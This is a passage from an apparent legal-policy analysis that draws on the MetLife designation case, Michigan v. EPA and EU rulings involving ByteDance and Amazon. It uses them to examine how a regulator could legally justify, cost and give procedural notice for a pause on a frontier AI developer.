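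She added that a measure of connections would be entirely consistent with Dodd-Frank's activities standard, which concerns a company's size and links to other firms. But the Council had invoked only the distress standard, which requires a causal connection between the company's distress and serious damage to the economy, so that measure could not support its decision.

The Council might have had an easier case if it had invoked both standards. In its 2012 guidance it wrote that it expected them to overlap a good deal in practice, as the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Brief for Appellant* (2016) points out. Where a pause law offers two routes to naming a developer, the official should consider both and state which evidence supports each, because a court will not count evidence offered under one route toward the other.

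### The case for the Council

On appeal, 23 professors supported the Council. In *Brief of Professors of Administrative Law and Financial Regulation as Amici Curiae*, Barr, Metzger and Jackson (2016) argued on their behalf that the judge had asked for something no regulator could provide. To predict the effects of a large firm's failure, the Council would have to forecast how millions of people in the markets would respond to the news and then to one another's responses, both if the firm failed alone and if its failure set off others. Scholars who had examined attempts to quantify such effects called the results guesswork.

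The professors also pointed to a causal account in the Council's 341-page decision. If MetLife had defaulted, shares in 65 money market funds, which investors treat as nearly as safe as cash, could have fallen below their usual value of one dollar. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, trouble at a single such fund set off a run on the whole sector, which then held $3 trillion. The Council had also explained how MetLife's collapse could overwhelm the state associations that guarantee some insurance policies. This account described who would be hurt and how the harm would spread, though it did not forecast total losses.

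Their best point about the guidance was that its two groups of categories were never separate. The Council had written in 2012 that leverage both raises the risk of distress and makes its effects worse, so it could reasonably use leverage to judge the effects. And if the Council had to establish a company's vulnerability first, it could not consider seven of the ten factors Congress required until it had done so. Congress also did not ask for a likelihood. Dodd-Frank lets the Council act when distress "could" pose a threat, while elsewhere the same law uses "would".

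They argued, finally, that the judge should have deferred to the Council's reading of its own guidance. That argument is weaker since *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), in which the Supreme Court kept deference to agencies' readings of their own regulations, but only where the text remains genuinely ambiguous after a judge has tried every ordinary way of interpreting it. An agency also gets no deference for a reading it adopts merely to defend itself in court.

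The Council argued in its brief that the ruling required it to predict the precise impact of a company's distress, an "impossible task" that it had never set itself. MetLife responded in its *Brief for Appellee* (2016) that the judge had not demanded clairvoyance, and that the Council had relied on speculation where it needed concrete evidence and logical inference.

The opinion gives some support to both sides. When the judge lists what the Council never projected, she seems to want figures. Elsewhere she objects that the Council refused to do the analysis at all, and a rough estimate with stated assumptions might have met that objection. MetLife's interpretation fits better with a standard of review that is supposed to be deferential. The appeals court heard argument in October 2016 but had not ruled when MetLife and the Financial Stability Oversight Council filed their *Joint Stipulated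 Motion to Voluntarily Dismiss Appeal* (2018). A trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, so the next one could side with the professors.

### Prediction on thin evidence

Supreme Court cases outside finance also suggest that regulators can act on uncertain predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that certain nuclear wastes, once permanently buried, would have no significant effect on the environment. The Court unanimously upheld the assumption, although nobody could be sure it would hold over thousands of years. As Barr and colleagues emphasise, the Court held that judges must generally be "at their most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science.

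The second case is *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021). The FCC had relaxed limits on how many newspapers and broadcast stations one company could own, after concluding from data with large gaps that this was unlikely to reduce ownership by women and minorities. An appeals court blocked the changes, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that agencies have no general duty to conduct their own statistical studies, and that the FCC had made a reasonable judgement on the evidence it had.

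Neither case excuses an agency from explaining how it got from weak evidence to a conclusion. The nuclear regulator had disclosed the uncertainty in its assumption about buried waste and explained that it had overestimated other releases in the same calculation, which helped to offset the risk that the assumption was too optimistic. The FCC had repeatedly asked the public for better data and explained how it interpreted the little it received. The Council ran into difficulty because it had published a standard for serious damage and then did not explain how its evidence met that standard.

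Both cases also concerned rules for a whole industry, so they might be less useful to an official naming one AI developer. A judge may accept a broad assumption about nuclear waste more readily than one about a single company's next model. Deference would probably also depend on who made the prediction. A department with its own testers and access to the models could claim expertise more convincingly than one that relied on press reports and developers' announcements.

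### Rewriting the guidance

Before MetLife, the Council had designated the insurers AIG and Prudential and the lender GE Capital, all in 2013. It released those three between 2016 and 2018. It has designated no other company under section 113 since MetLife, but it has kept rewriting the guidance.

In December 2019, during the first Trump administration, the Financial Stability Oversight Council replaced its 2012 guidance on designating companies. It committed to addressing risky activities across a market before singling out companies, assessing how likely a company was to fall into distress, and weighing costs against benefits. It also raised the level of damage that would count as a threat from "significant" to "severe". In November 2023, under President Biden, the Council dropped the three commitments and defined a threat as something that could substantially impair the financial system's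 ability to support economic activity.

In 2019 the Council adopted something close to MetLife's view of vulnerability, and in 2023 it returned to the view it had defended in court. Each time it acknowledged the change, took public comments and gave its reasons, which it had not done in 2014. No court has tested either version, because the Council named no company under either.

A third rewrite began in March 2026. ABA Banking Journal's *FSOC proposes new guidelines for determining nonbank risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that the proposal would bring back several elements of the 2019 guidance and add an "off-ramp". Before designating a company, the Council would tell it or its regulators what steps could remove the danger and allow time to take them. The Council would also consider economic growth and economic security when judging risks to financial stability. The MortgagePoint's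 *Treasury Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations* (2026) reports that the vote was unanimous and that the Council would again assess the likelihood of distress.

The Council was still working on a final version at its July meeting, where staff briefed it on the public comments, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience and Regulatory* (2026) mentions votes only on the budget and the minutes at the next meeting, on 29 September. No final version had been found by early December 2026, so the 2023 guidance presumably still applies.

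A regulator of AI could expect similar reversals when administrations change. The *Fox* rule allows them as long as the agency is open about them. The risk is greatest for a new official who disagrees with a predecessor's guidance and has to name a developer before there is time to replace it. That official should either follow the old guidance or explain in the decision itself why it no longer applies.

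### From one developer's results to another's danger

How the guidance holdings would apply to a pause is a matter of inference. Suppose a regulator makes a threshold finding that developer A's model can carry out serious cyberattacks with little human help, and the law lets the regulator also bind developers close behind A. The finding shows that a developer can reach that level with current methods and something like A's resources, so it is reasonable to ask how soon developer B might get there. It is not evidence about B's model. The Council used the events of 2008 in much the same way. Those events showed that one firm's failure could start a run on money market funds, but the Council still had to explain why MetLife's failure might do so.

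The obvious evidence about B would be its chips, spending, staff and scores on public tests. A decision that only listed these would have much the same weakness as the $30.6 billion figure. They show that B is large and well equipped, as the exposures showed that MetLife was well connected, but not what B is likely to build or what would happen next.

The decision would need to set out a chain from capability to access to harm. For capability, the official would estimate how likely B is to reach the same level, and by when. The official might compare B's results with A's on the same tests over the past two years and find that B has usually followed four to seven months later. B's current training run and recent hiring would help show whether the pattern was likely to continue. If B had fallen further behind with each new model, the official would have to address that too. Because there would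 be few past cases, the official would have reason to give a range and say how uncertain it is.

Access is about how the capability could get out of B's hands or control. B might release the model to the public, sell it to a few customers, or lose it to thieves. A model could also cause damage while still inside the company, as the breach of Hugging Face showed, so the absence of a planned release would not rule out danger. But each route needs its own evidence. The decision should discuss B's security if the official relies on theft, and B's plans and record if the official relies on release.

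A published definition matters most when the regulator has to show harm. If its guidance described the danger as attacks that could shut down essential services over a wide area, evidence that the model could steal passwords would not be enough. The official would have to explain how people with the model could cause damage on that scale, and why existing defences would probably not stop them. A figure for the expected damage would help if there were a sound way to estimate it. Otherwise the official could compare past attacks and explain what the model would make easier, faster or cheaper.

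B might rely on its safeguards as MetLife relied on collateral, arguing that its model refuses dangerous requests and that outside testers found the refusals hard to defeat. The official could reply that refusals do not help if someone steals the model and removes them. That may well be true, but it changes the source of the danger from release to theft, as the Council's answer about collateral changed it from exposures to asset sales. The official would then have to show in the decision that theft was a realistic danger at B, and stop counting the danger from release as though the safeguards did not exist.

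The official must also decide whether to assume that B will reach the dangerous level or to estimate how likely this is. The court faulted the Council over the equivalent choice in MetLife. If the regulator's guidance listed computing power and recent test scores as signs of how close a developer was to that level, but its decision assumed B would reach it and discussed only the harm, B would have almost the same argument as MetLife. The regulator could avoid this by announcing beforehand that it would assume any developer above a set figure will reach the dangerous level. But that would cover developers with little prospect of catching up, and a court might find it unreasonable unless Congress had approved it in the statute.

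An estimate seems safer. The guidance could commit the regulator to judging, from all the evidence together, whether a developer had a substantial chance of reaching the level within, say, nine months. An official could apply that standard without giving an exact probability. If the law instead used a presumption like the DMA's, numerical thresholds would replace some of this reasoning at the start, but the official would still need it to answer a serious rebuttal from a developer.

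### Guidance when the tests keep changing

Tests of AI models go out of date quickly. A test stops separating developers once they all score near the top, and its results become doubtful if the questions have leaked into training data. Better ways of prompting a model, or of connecting it to other software, can reveal abilities that the same test missed a few months earlier. The Council kept its 2012 guidance for more than seven years, but an AI regulator that tied its guidance to particular tests might need to change it every few months. Each change would be another chance to depart from a published standard without noticing.

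The regulator can reduce this risk by describing the danger it wants to prevent separately from the tests it uses to detect it. The description of the danger, such as a model's ability to carry out a complete attack on a well-defended network, might last for years. The tests could go in a dated annex that the regulator would review on a fixed schedule and could update at any time. In 2023, the Council similarly put its methods for analysing risk in a separate document from its guidance on designating companies.

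Collyer treated the 2012 guidance like a formal rule because the Council had invited public comment on it. Barr and colleagues objected that this would discourage agencies from asking for comments. They also pointed out that if the guidance had the force of a rule, the Council would have had to obey it until it completed a new rulemaking, and could not have departed from it in the MetLife decision even with an explanation. The regulator should therefore keep its list of tests out of any binding rule. It could define the danger by rule, if the statute lets it, and issue the annex of tests as guidance, which it could change without a formal comment period as long as it explained each change.

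The regulator should present the annex as a starting point. If it promised to judge every model by the listed tests, a developer that scored just under the line on all of them could object to any other evidence. It could instead commit to considering the listed tests together with any other reliable evidence, and to explaining why whenever it relied mainly on something else. The Supreme Court's treatment of the FDA suggests that judges will accept guidance with this kind of flexibility. But if the annex were too flexible, developers would not know what to measure or which results to worry about.

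A new test may give a different result from the one it replaces. Suppose developer B had scored below the danger level on the old test for a year and then scored above it on the new one. Under *Fox*, the regulator would have to explain its decision more fully if its new findings contradicted the old ones, and B might say that it had planned its spending around the old results. Running both tests side by side for a time would help, as would publishing several models' scores on each. If there was no time for that, the decision could report both results and explain why the newer one deserved more weight. It should also state which version of the annex applied, since a new one might come out between the first letter to the company and the final decision.

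The official also needs to treat companies consistently. If the official named B on the basis of one test and C on the basis of another, each company could ask why it had not received the other's test. There may be a good reason, such as C refusing access to its unreleased model, which left the official to rely on the version already on sale. But the official would need to write that reason down before either company sued.

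A regulator should be careful about copying the Council's newer promises. The Council can offer an off-ramp, a chance to fix the problem before being named, because a large insurer's finances change slowly. An AI regulator that made the same promise might have to wait while the developer finished the training run that the pause was meant to stop. If it also promised to try industry-wide measures before naming anyone, it would have to explain during an emergency why a general rule would not work. The regulator could instead let a developer that fixed the problem after the pause began ask for an early end to the order.

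Since *Loper Bright*, a judge may disregard an agency's definition of a legal phrase that Congress did not authorise it to define, but the agency would still have to follow that definition or explain why it had not. Guidance on the meaning of the law is therefore less useful to a regulator than it was, but just as risky. Guidance on evidence is a better use of its effort, since courts still defer to agencies on evidence.

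The European Commission would face a similar constraint if it imposed a pause. Guidance did not decide ByteDance's case, because the Commission could rely on the figures in the DMA itself. But in *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about price-fixing fines, the Court of Justice held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules for how it will act. It cannot depart from those rules in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. If the Commission published a method for judging how dangerous AI models were and then used a different one for a single developer, that developer could rely on the same principle.

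## Weighing the cost of the pause

Collyer ruled for MetLife on a second ground, holding that the Council's refusal to consider what designation would cost the company was also arbitrary and capricious. She relied on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Michigan v. EPA* (2015). A pause would cost an AI developer far more of its business than designation cost MetLife, so an official would need to know how broadly that holding applies.

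### Michigan v. EPA

The *Michigan* case concerned mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants. Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate these emissions if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". The EPA found that it was, and treated cost as irrelevant to that finding. It estimated that the rules would cost power plants $9.6 billion a year. The direct benefits it could put a price on were $4 million to $6 million a year, but the rules would also cut other pollutants, bringing total benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion.

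The Supreme Court ruled against the EPA by five votes to four. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that "appropriate" is a broad word that naturally takes in every relevant factor, including cost. The Harvard Law Review comment *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) explains that the Court did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis and left open whether the EPA could count indirect benefits. The Court also said that "any disadvantage could be termed a cost", so cost includes much more than the expense of complying. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, agreed that agencies should nearly always consider cost, but thought the EPA could do so later, when it set the emission limits.

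### The argument over MetLife's costs

MetLife claimed that designation would impose "billions of dollars" in regulatory costs and force it to raise prices and leave some markets. The Council replied in its final decision that no law required it to do the cost-benefit analysis MetLife wanted.

The Council pointed out in court that Congress had expressly required cost analysis in neighbouring parts of Dodd-Frank, for example before a certification programme for financial counsellors could be created, but not in section 113. Collyer answered that the Supreme Court had rejected the same inference in *Michigan*. Some older appeals court decisions had excused agencies from weighing costs unless Congress told them to, but she doubted that those decisions were still good law.

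She still needed a basis in the text of section 113, and she found it in the catch-all factor's words "deems appropriate". She reasoned that because "appropriate" had required the EPA to consider cost, it required the Council to consider cost too, provided that cost was "risk-related", as the catch-all also demands.

The Council argued that it did not have to consider the cost of designation to MetLife, because the statutory test was whether the company's distress could threaten the financial system, and compliance costs had no bearing on that. Judge Collyer answered that the Council had promised in its own guidance to assess vulnerability, so "risk" had to include the risk that MetLife would get into trouble. MetLife had argued that billions in new costs could make it more vulnerable, and the Council had never responded. Without a response, she wrote, nobody could know whether the designation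 did "significantly more harm than good", quoting *Michigan v. EPA*.

The Council's last argument was that it could consider cost later, because the Federal Reserve had not yet written its standards for insurers and their cost was unknown. This was close to Kagan's argument in *Michigan*, and Collyer rejected it for the reason the majority had given there. The Council's decision had treated cost as irrelevant instead of leaving it for later, and a new reason offered in court came too late. She also noted that the Council had assumed the benefits of the same unwritten standards.

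An official who imposed a pause could make little use of the timing argument, because the official would know the central duty, to stop the specified work, on the first day. The official might not know how long the pause would last, but could estimate the cost of the initial period and reassess it before renewing the order.

### How far the holding reaches

Collyer's reading of the catch-all is open to question. In the Clean Air Act, "appropriate" describes the decision to regulate, whereas in section 113 it describes the extra factors that the Council may consider. The word "deems" also suggests that the Council chooses those factors. On appeal, Better Markets (2016), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argued that the Council had not deemed cost an appropriate risk-related factor and that *Michigan* did not require it to.

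The step from cost to risk also depended on the 2012 guidance. The Council's 2023 guidance no longer commits it to assessing how likely a company is to fall into distress, so a judge reviewing a new designation would have less support for that step. But even without that guidance, if the cost of a measure could cause the harm the measure is meant to prevent, an agency that ignores this has overlooked part of the danger.

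Jack Lew, the Treasury secretary who chaired the Council, complained that Judge Collyer had demanded a formal cost-benefit analysis that Congress had not asked for. Hal Scott, a Harvard law professor, disagreed in The Washington Times (2016), arguing that she had required the Council only to consider whether designation would itself pose a risk to MetLife or the markets, which is much less work than measuring costs. Scott's reading fits the opinion better, because Collyer never told the Council what method to use and objected to its refusal to consider cost at all.

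Readers of *Michigan* disagree about its reach in much the same way. The *Michigan v. EPA* article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, takes the broad view that agencies must give some consideration to cost unless the statute rules it out. *Ascendancy of the Cost Benefit State* (2020), whose authors strongly favour weighing benefits against costs, describes the Court as reading a statute's silence to permit such analysis, which is less than requiring it. The narrowest reading confines the case to the word "appropriate", and even there the Court left room for exceptions. *Supreme Court Decides Michigan v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a summary by the law firm FaegreBD, quotes the Court's remark that in some settings "appropriate and necessary" does not include cost.

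Later cases have not settled the matter. In *Mingo Logan Coal v. EPA* (2016), the federal appeals court in Washington reviewed an EPA decision to withdraw one mine's permission to dump waste in certain streams. A decision about one mine is closer to designation than an industry-wide rule is. Two of the three judges upheld the decision without ruling on cost, because the company had not properly raised it. The third, Brett Kavanaugh, relied on *Michigan* to argue that the EPA had to consider the cost to the people who depended on the mine. Kavanaugh now sits on the Supreme Court, and Scalia's opinion in *Michigan* had borrowed its description of "appropriate" from one of Kavanaugh's earlier opinions. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court cited *Michigan* for a different point, that words like "appropriate" leave an agency some flexibility.

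Collyer's ruling carries limited weight by itself. A company designated under section 113 can sue in Washington or in its home district, and no judge in either place has to follow her. MetLife would have won on its argument about the guidance alone. But her concern about cost comes from the Supreme Court, and briefly discussing cost takes much less effort than defending a lawsuit over leaving it out. A US official who names a developer should therefore include that discussion unless the statute clearly forbids it.

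### Proportionality in the European Union

Under the DMA, cost has almost no place in the decision to designate a company. Under Recital 23, the Commission should disregard arguments that a company's conduct makes the market more efficient. After designation, Article 9 lets a gatekeeper ask the Commission to suspend a particular duty if exceptional circumstances beyond its control mean that compliance would endanger the viability of its business in the EU. Otherwise, a company that objects to the cost has to rely on the freedom to conduct a business under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A law may limit that freedom only if the limit is proportionate, meaning that it suits its purpose and goes no further than necessary.

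Amazon tried this against the Digital Services Act after the Commission designated its online store in April 2023. It accepted that the store had enough users to qualify, so it could not usefully attack the Commission's findings. It argued instead that the legislature had been wrong to place the extra duties on marketplaces of that size. The General Court of the European Union rejected the challenge on 19 November 2025 (*Judgment of the General Court*, 2025).

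The judges agreed that the duties interfered with Amazon's freedom. A designated platform must, among other things, assess and reduce the risks its service creates, pay for an independent audit, and pay the Commission a supervisory fee. But the legislature has broad discretion over economic and social choices, and a court will intervene only if a measure is "manifestly inappropriate" for its purpose. Protecting consumers can justify even substantial losses for some companies.

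Amazon said that the legislature could have left marketplaces out, or judged platforms individually instead of by a user count. The General Court of the European Union held that the existence of a milder option does not by itself make a law unlawful. Individual assessment would also have delayed the duties and used resources the Commission needed for enforcement. That reasoning would help defend a pause law that used numerical thresholds to act quickly.

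Amazon also did little to prove its costs. It claimed that having to publish details of advertisements would make its store less attractive to advertisers than platforms without that duty, but the judges found no evidence for this. Its economic study relied on research from 1953, and the judges could not tell whether that research applied to online platforms. Neither Amazon nor the trade association supporting it estimated the cost of changing its computer systems. The judges added that even if the impact assessment had underestimated the costs, that would not have made the law disproportionate. Collyer, by contrast, did not test whether MetLife's figure of "billions of dollars" was right before faulting the Council for ignoring it.

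Tar (2026), in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*, reported Amazon's appeal in February. MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026) reports that the Commission has appealed too, arguing that the judges should not have let Amazon use a challenge to its designation to attack certain provisions of the law. No ruling on either appeal was known by early December 2026.

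A pause would be harder to defend than the duties on Amazon. The judges observed that those duties did not stop Amazon from running a marketplace, and a limit on a Charter right must leave the essence of the right intact. A developer under a pause could argue that its business is building new models, which the order forbids. The official could answer that the halt is temporary and that the developer can still sell its existing products. If the law let the official choose which developers to bind and for how long, the court would review those choices as well as the legislature's, and it might give the official less discretion than the legislature. In the pause's favor, preventing a catastrophe is a weightier aim than protecting shoppers.

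### The costs of a pause

Collyer considered only the costs to MetLife, but the definition of cost in *Michigan* would also include harm to customers and the public. For a pause, an official would need to address at least the costs below.

| Cost | Public evidence available in 2026 | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | Reported sales; the effect of earlier suspensions | How many sales depend on the halted model |
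| Idle computers and staff | Announced spending; rental prices for chips | How much capacity could move to permitted work |
| Delayed medical and scientific uses | Published results from existing models | What an unfinished model would have achieved |
| Delayed safety work | Safety and incident reports | Which improvements need new training |
| Ground lost to developers not bound | Public test scores and release dates | Whether rivals would speed up |

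Lost revenue and idle capacity are the easiest costs to estimate. Amuse on X interprets the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for outside assessment as $5 billion of revenue, and $10 billion of AI spending over three years. In 90 days, a developer exactly at those thresholds would take in about $1.2 billion and spend about $820 million on AI. A 90-day pause on training would probably cost it less than these amounts while the pause lasted, because its existing products would stay on sale and some of its computers could serve customers. It could lose more afterwards if a rival released a better model in the meantime. Most of the largest laboratories are private companies and publish few accounts, so the official should ask each developer for its own figures.

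Two events in 2026 offer more direct evidence. Anthropic's sales before and after its forced suspension in June would help show the cost of a ban on deployment. Mynavi News reported that Anthropic was also postponing the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. A developer that has chosen to delay a training run would find it harder to claim that a similar mandatory delay would ruin it, although a company that sets its own delay can choose when it starts and ends.

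The harm from delaying medical uses is much harder to estimate, because nobody knows what the next model could do. Researchers could keep using existing models, so they would lose only the added benefit of a better one. A developer's general claim that AI will cure diseases would be as vague as the Council's statement that investors "could sustain losses". The official could ask the developer to identify projects that depend on the halted model, then either exempt them or explain why the danger outweighs their benefits.

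The order should be drafted with particular care for its effect on safety work. A ban on modifying models, like the one in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, could prevent a developer from correcting a dangerous flaw in a model already in use. The order could also hinder defenders, who use capable models to find weaknesses in software before attackers do. An official could reduce both harms by allowing security fixes under supervision, and should explain any refusal to do so in the decision.

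A pause that lets developers outside the order catch up may have smaller benefits as well as higher costs. Suppose the leading developer is four months ahead of a foreign rival that the order cannot reach. If the rival keeps to its usual pace, a 90-day pause cuts the lead to about one month, and one renewal puts the leader two months behind. If the rival then reached the dangerous level with weaker safeguards, the pause might have achieved little. The official would have to explain why a delay was still worthwhile, for example because it would give hospitals and power companies time to strengthen their defences.

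A halted developer could make arguments that closely parallel MetLife's unanswered claim. It could say that lost income would force it to cut security staff, or that its engineers would leave for companies the order did not cover. Either might increase the danger that the pause was supposed to reduce. The official need not accept these claims, but should answer them in the decision, since Collyer relied on the Council's failure to respond to MetLife.

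The official should also consider the cost to each named company separately. A total for the whole industry might justify a pause in general without showing why it should include a small laboratory with one product and no other income. Leaving that laboratory out would spare it the loss but give it a chance to catch up with the developers that had stopped. The official would have to compare those two effects for each company, since the answer may differ.

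The benefits of a pause are the hardest part to put in dollars. The Harvard Law Review's comment observes that agencies can price the equipment needed to meet a pollution standard far more easily than the resulting health gains, and a catastrophe that may never happen is harder still to price. Circular A-4, the White House budget office's 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis, suggests working out how large an uncertain benefit would have to be to cover the known cost. If a pause cost $3 billion and would help prevent an attack causing $300 billion of damage, it would pay for itself by lowering the chance of that attack by one percentage point. The official could then explain why a reduction of that size was plausible without claiming to know the exact probability. A judge could still reject the comparison if nothing in the record supported the damage figure.

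Indirect benefits may not count in full. A pause ordered because of cyberattacks might also delay models that could help someone make a biological weapon. In *Michigan*, the Supreme Court left open whether agencies can rely on such indirect benefits. The appeals court in Washington accepted some in *U.S. Sugar v. EPA* (2016), but a federal district court has since struck down a regulation because the agency relied primarily on them. The official would be safer showing that the danger named in the threshold finding is enough on its own to justify the pause.

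### Settling the question in the statute

Congress could remove most of this uncertainty. The Supreme Court has reached different results on cost in three environmental cases because the statutes used different words.

| Words in the statute | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "requisite to protect the public health" | *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001) | The EPA may not consider cost |
| "best technology available for minimizing adverse environmental impact" | *Entergy v. Riverkeeper* (2009) | The EPA may consider cost |
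| "appropriate and necessary" | *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) | The EPA must consider cost |

A drafter who wanted to keep cost out could follow the statute at issue in *Whitman* and direct the secretary to impose whatever halt is "requisite to protect public safety". An explicit ban on considering the developer's costs would be clearer still. Excluding costs would make an emergency order quicker to write and harder to challenge. It would also prevent the secretary from considering whether a pause would do more harm than good, except where the harm was itself a danger to the public, such as the danger from a foreign rival with weaker safeguards.

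A law that doesn't mention cost is riskier for the official than it used to be. In *Entergy*, the Court deferred to the EPA's reading of the statute, but after *Loper Bright* a judge would decide independently whether such a law required the official to consider cost. Drafters should also check minor clauses for the word "appropriate", because Judge Collyer based a duty to consider cost on its use in a catch-all at the end of a list.

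As a middle course, the law could require the secretary to consider cost but limit how much consideration is needed. It could list the costs that matter, let the secretary rely on the information available at the time, and state that no one has to express those costs in money. It could also set when cost must be considered. A provisional order like the one in the FRONTIER Act might need only a finding of danger, while a final order would need a short statement on cost and each renewal a fuller one. The statute itself would then support the timing argument that failed for the Council.

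A pause law should also say what a court can do if the regulator failed to analyze cost. In *Michigan*, the Supreme Court did not cancel the EPA's rule, which stayed in force while the agency reconsidered. Dodd-Frank did not let Judge Collyer leave MetLife's designation in place this way. A pause law could let a judge send the decision back for a proper discussion of cost while the developer remains bound by the pause.

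The EU legislature could not exclude cost in the same way, because no regulation can override the Charter. It could weigh the burden when writing the law and require designation of every developer above a stated threshold, as the Digital Services Act does for platforms. A developer challenging the cost would then have to show that the threshold or the duties were manifestly inappropriate, which Amazon failed to show in its own case. If the law instead let the Commission choose among developers, the Commission would have to justify the burden on each one it named.

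## Giving the company notice, a hearing and reasons

An official who has evidence of danger and has addressed the cost must still present the case to the developer before naming it. That process took the Council 17 months with MetLife and the Commission 64 days with ByteDance. A pause might require a faster process, so the official needs to know which steps a court would allow to be shortened.

### The two timetables

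The Council examined companies in three stages and did not notify them during the first two. MetLife learned that it was under scrutiny only in the third, when the Council invited it to submit material. Under Dodd-Frank, a company that receives a proposed designation has 30 days to request a hearing. The Council must hold the hearing within 30 days of the request and decide within 60 days of the hearing.

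The European procedure began with a notification from ByteDance. The dates below come from Collyer's MetLife ruling and the EU General Court's *Bytedance v Commission* (2024).

| Step | MetLife | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|
| Contact before the formal start | None | At least four meetings, December 2022 to June 2023 |
| Formal start | Council's notice, 16 July 2013 | Company's notification, with its arguments, 3 July 2023 |
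| Exchanges before draft reasons | 12 meetings with staff over a year | None recorded |
| Draft reasons | Proposed designation, 4 September 2014 | Preliminary views, 26 July 2023 |
| Company's answer | Hearing on 3 November, with written material before and after | Letter on 2 August, meeting on 17 August |
| Decision | 18 December 2014, by nine votes to one | 5 September 2023 |
| Draft reasons to decision | 105 days | 41 days |

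Most of the difference in time comes before the draft reasons. The Council spent almost 14 months working out how MetLife's distress might spread, while the Commission could start from user numbers and arguments that ByteDance had already filed. ByteDance also had longer than the 64 days to prepare, since it first met the Commission more than eight months before the decision.

Insurance Journal's *MetLife Seeks Documents from Systemic Risk Panel* (2015) reported that the Council had since begun giving companies more warning and more chances to comment.

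### ByteDance's claim that the Commission did not hear it

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to be heard before an institution takes an individual measure that would harm them. ByteDance argued that the Commission had relied on points of fact and law that the company never had a chance to answer.

The DMA's article on hearings doesn't list this kind of designation, in which the Commission rejects a company's arguments without a market investigation. The EU General Court held that the right to be heard applied anyway, because it is a general principle of EU law that binds the institutions even when the legislation does not mention it. An EU pause law could not remove the right by leaving it out.

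ByteDance complained about four points, but the documents showed that it had been able to respond on two of them. It said it had no chance to discuss how the Commission would treat evidence not expressed in figures, but its own minutes of the August meeting recorded a discussion of the relevant recital. It also objected to the comparison between TikTok and other social networks, but the preliminary views had already described TikTok as about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram, and ByteDance had answered that in its letter. The judges added that the right to be heard covers the facts and law behind a decision, but does not let a company see the authority's final position in advance.

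ByteDance was right on a third point. The two sides had argued about its claim to have no "ecosystem", meaning a family of linked services that helps to hold users. In its decision, the Commission then stated that ByteDance did have one, which it had never told the company it believed. The court found that this infringed ByteDance's right to be heard, but it did not annul the designation. To win on such a breach, a company must show that a different decision "cannot be totally ruled out" if it had been able to defend itself better. ByteDance failed this undemanding test because the Commission's other reasons for rejecting its argument had assumed that there was no ecosystem, and the court found those reasons sufficient.

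ByteDance's last complaint concerned a finding that people spent more time on TikTok than on rival networks, for which the Commission cited two online articles. The Commission accepted that it had not specifically heard ByteDance on this point. The court treated the finding as an extra reason, partly because the Commission had introduced it with the word "moreover", and noted that ByteDance had never disputed the fact itself.

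An official can follow the Commission's example by basing the main reasoning only on points the developer has had a chance to answer, so that a late addition is less likely to invalidate the decision. American courts also disregard agency errors that made no difference to the outcome. But if the official named developer B because of one test score that first appeared in the final decision, a court could not treat the failure to disclose it earlier as harmless, because there would be no case against B without that score.

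### Arguments and reasons fixed on the day of decision

In a US court, both sides are largely limited to what they said before the agency decided, so a company generally loses any argument it did not make to the agency. MetLife lost two arguments about its foreign investments this way. It conceded in court that the investments of American Life, its largely foreign insurer, did follow state law, but then argued that they were "strategic" rather than "portfolio" investments and that MetLife managed the business too closely for the statute's definition to apply. Apparently neither point had been raised before the Council, so Collyer held that MetLife had waived both, quoting an earlier description of the rule as "rooted in simple fairness".

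The matching rule for agencies comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped the managers of a company under reorganisation from benefiting from shares they had bought during the process. It based its order on principles that courts had developed for people in positions of trust. The Supreme Court held that those principles did not support the order, and refused to uphold it on grounds the agency might have used but hadn't. Collyer applied this rule when she rejected the Council's late argument about when to consider cost.

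A separate rule is that no party in court should save a new argument for the oral hearing. The Council did this with its claim to have explained its change of guidance. Collyer wrote that she could have disregarded the claim for that reason alone, and that she answered it only to help a higher court.

An official working quickly would find *Chenery* difficult to satisfy, because the court will judge the decision by the reasons written in the first few weeks. The official can still correct a mistake by making a new decision. The Securities and Exchange Commission did so after losing in 1943, reaching the same result with better reasons, and the Supreme Court upheld the new decision in 1947.

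The rule against new arguments gives the official a practical reason to disclose as much as possible beforehand, because a developer that knows a ground must answer it then or risk losing the chance to contest it in court. The EU General Court held in ByteDance's case that a company may still contest in court a point in the decision on which it could not comment earlier. A US judge might be equally unwilling to penalise a developer for failing to answer something it had never seen. But a developer with only a week to reply would probably object to everything, and the official would have very little time to deal with a long list of objections.

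### MetLife's complaint about the record

MetLife also made a broader constitutional complaint, which no court ruled on. Regulation Tomorrow's *As expected MetLife files suit to challenge SIFI designation* (2015) explains that the company objected to one body writing the criteria, building the case and then judging it. MetLife also said the Council had denied it the full record and relied partly on arguments that first appeared in the final decision.

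In its reply brief, MetLife (2016) claimed that the Council did not dispute that it had withheld the record before the decision and added new analysis at the end. MetLife quoted the Council as answering that designation "imposes no penalty" and that no company has a protected interest in never being designated. MetLife replied that the regulatory consequences were immediate and that another designated company was already breaking itself up.

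The judge seemed troubled by the procedure. Wink Intel's *Federal Judge Questions Validity of MetLife SIFI Designation* quotes her as saying at the February 2016 hearing that she could not see "a neutral third party in this adjudication". The government's lawyer called the arrangement a "blending of functions" and said MetLife had received a fair hearing.

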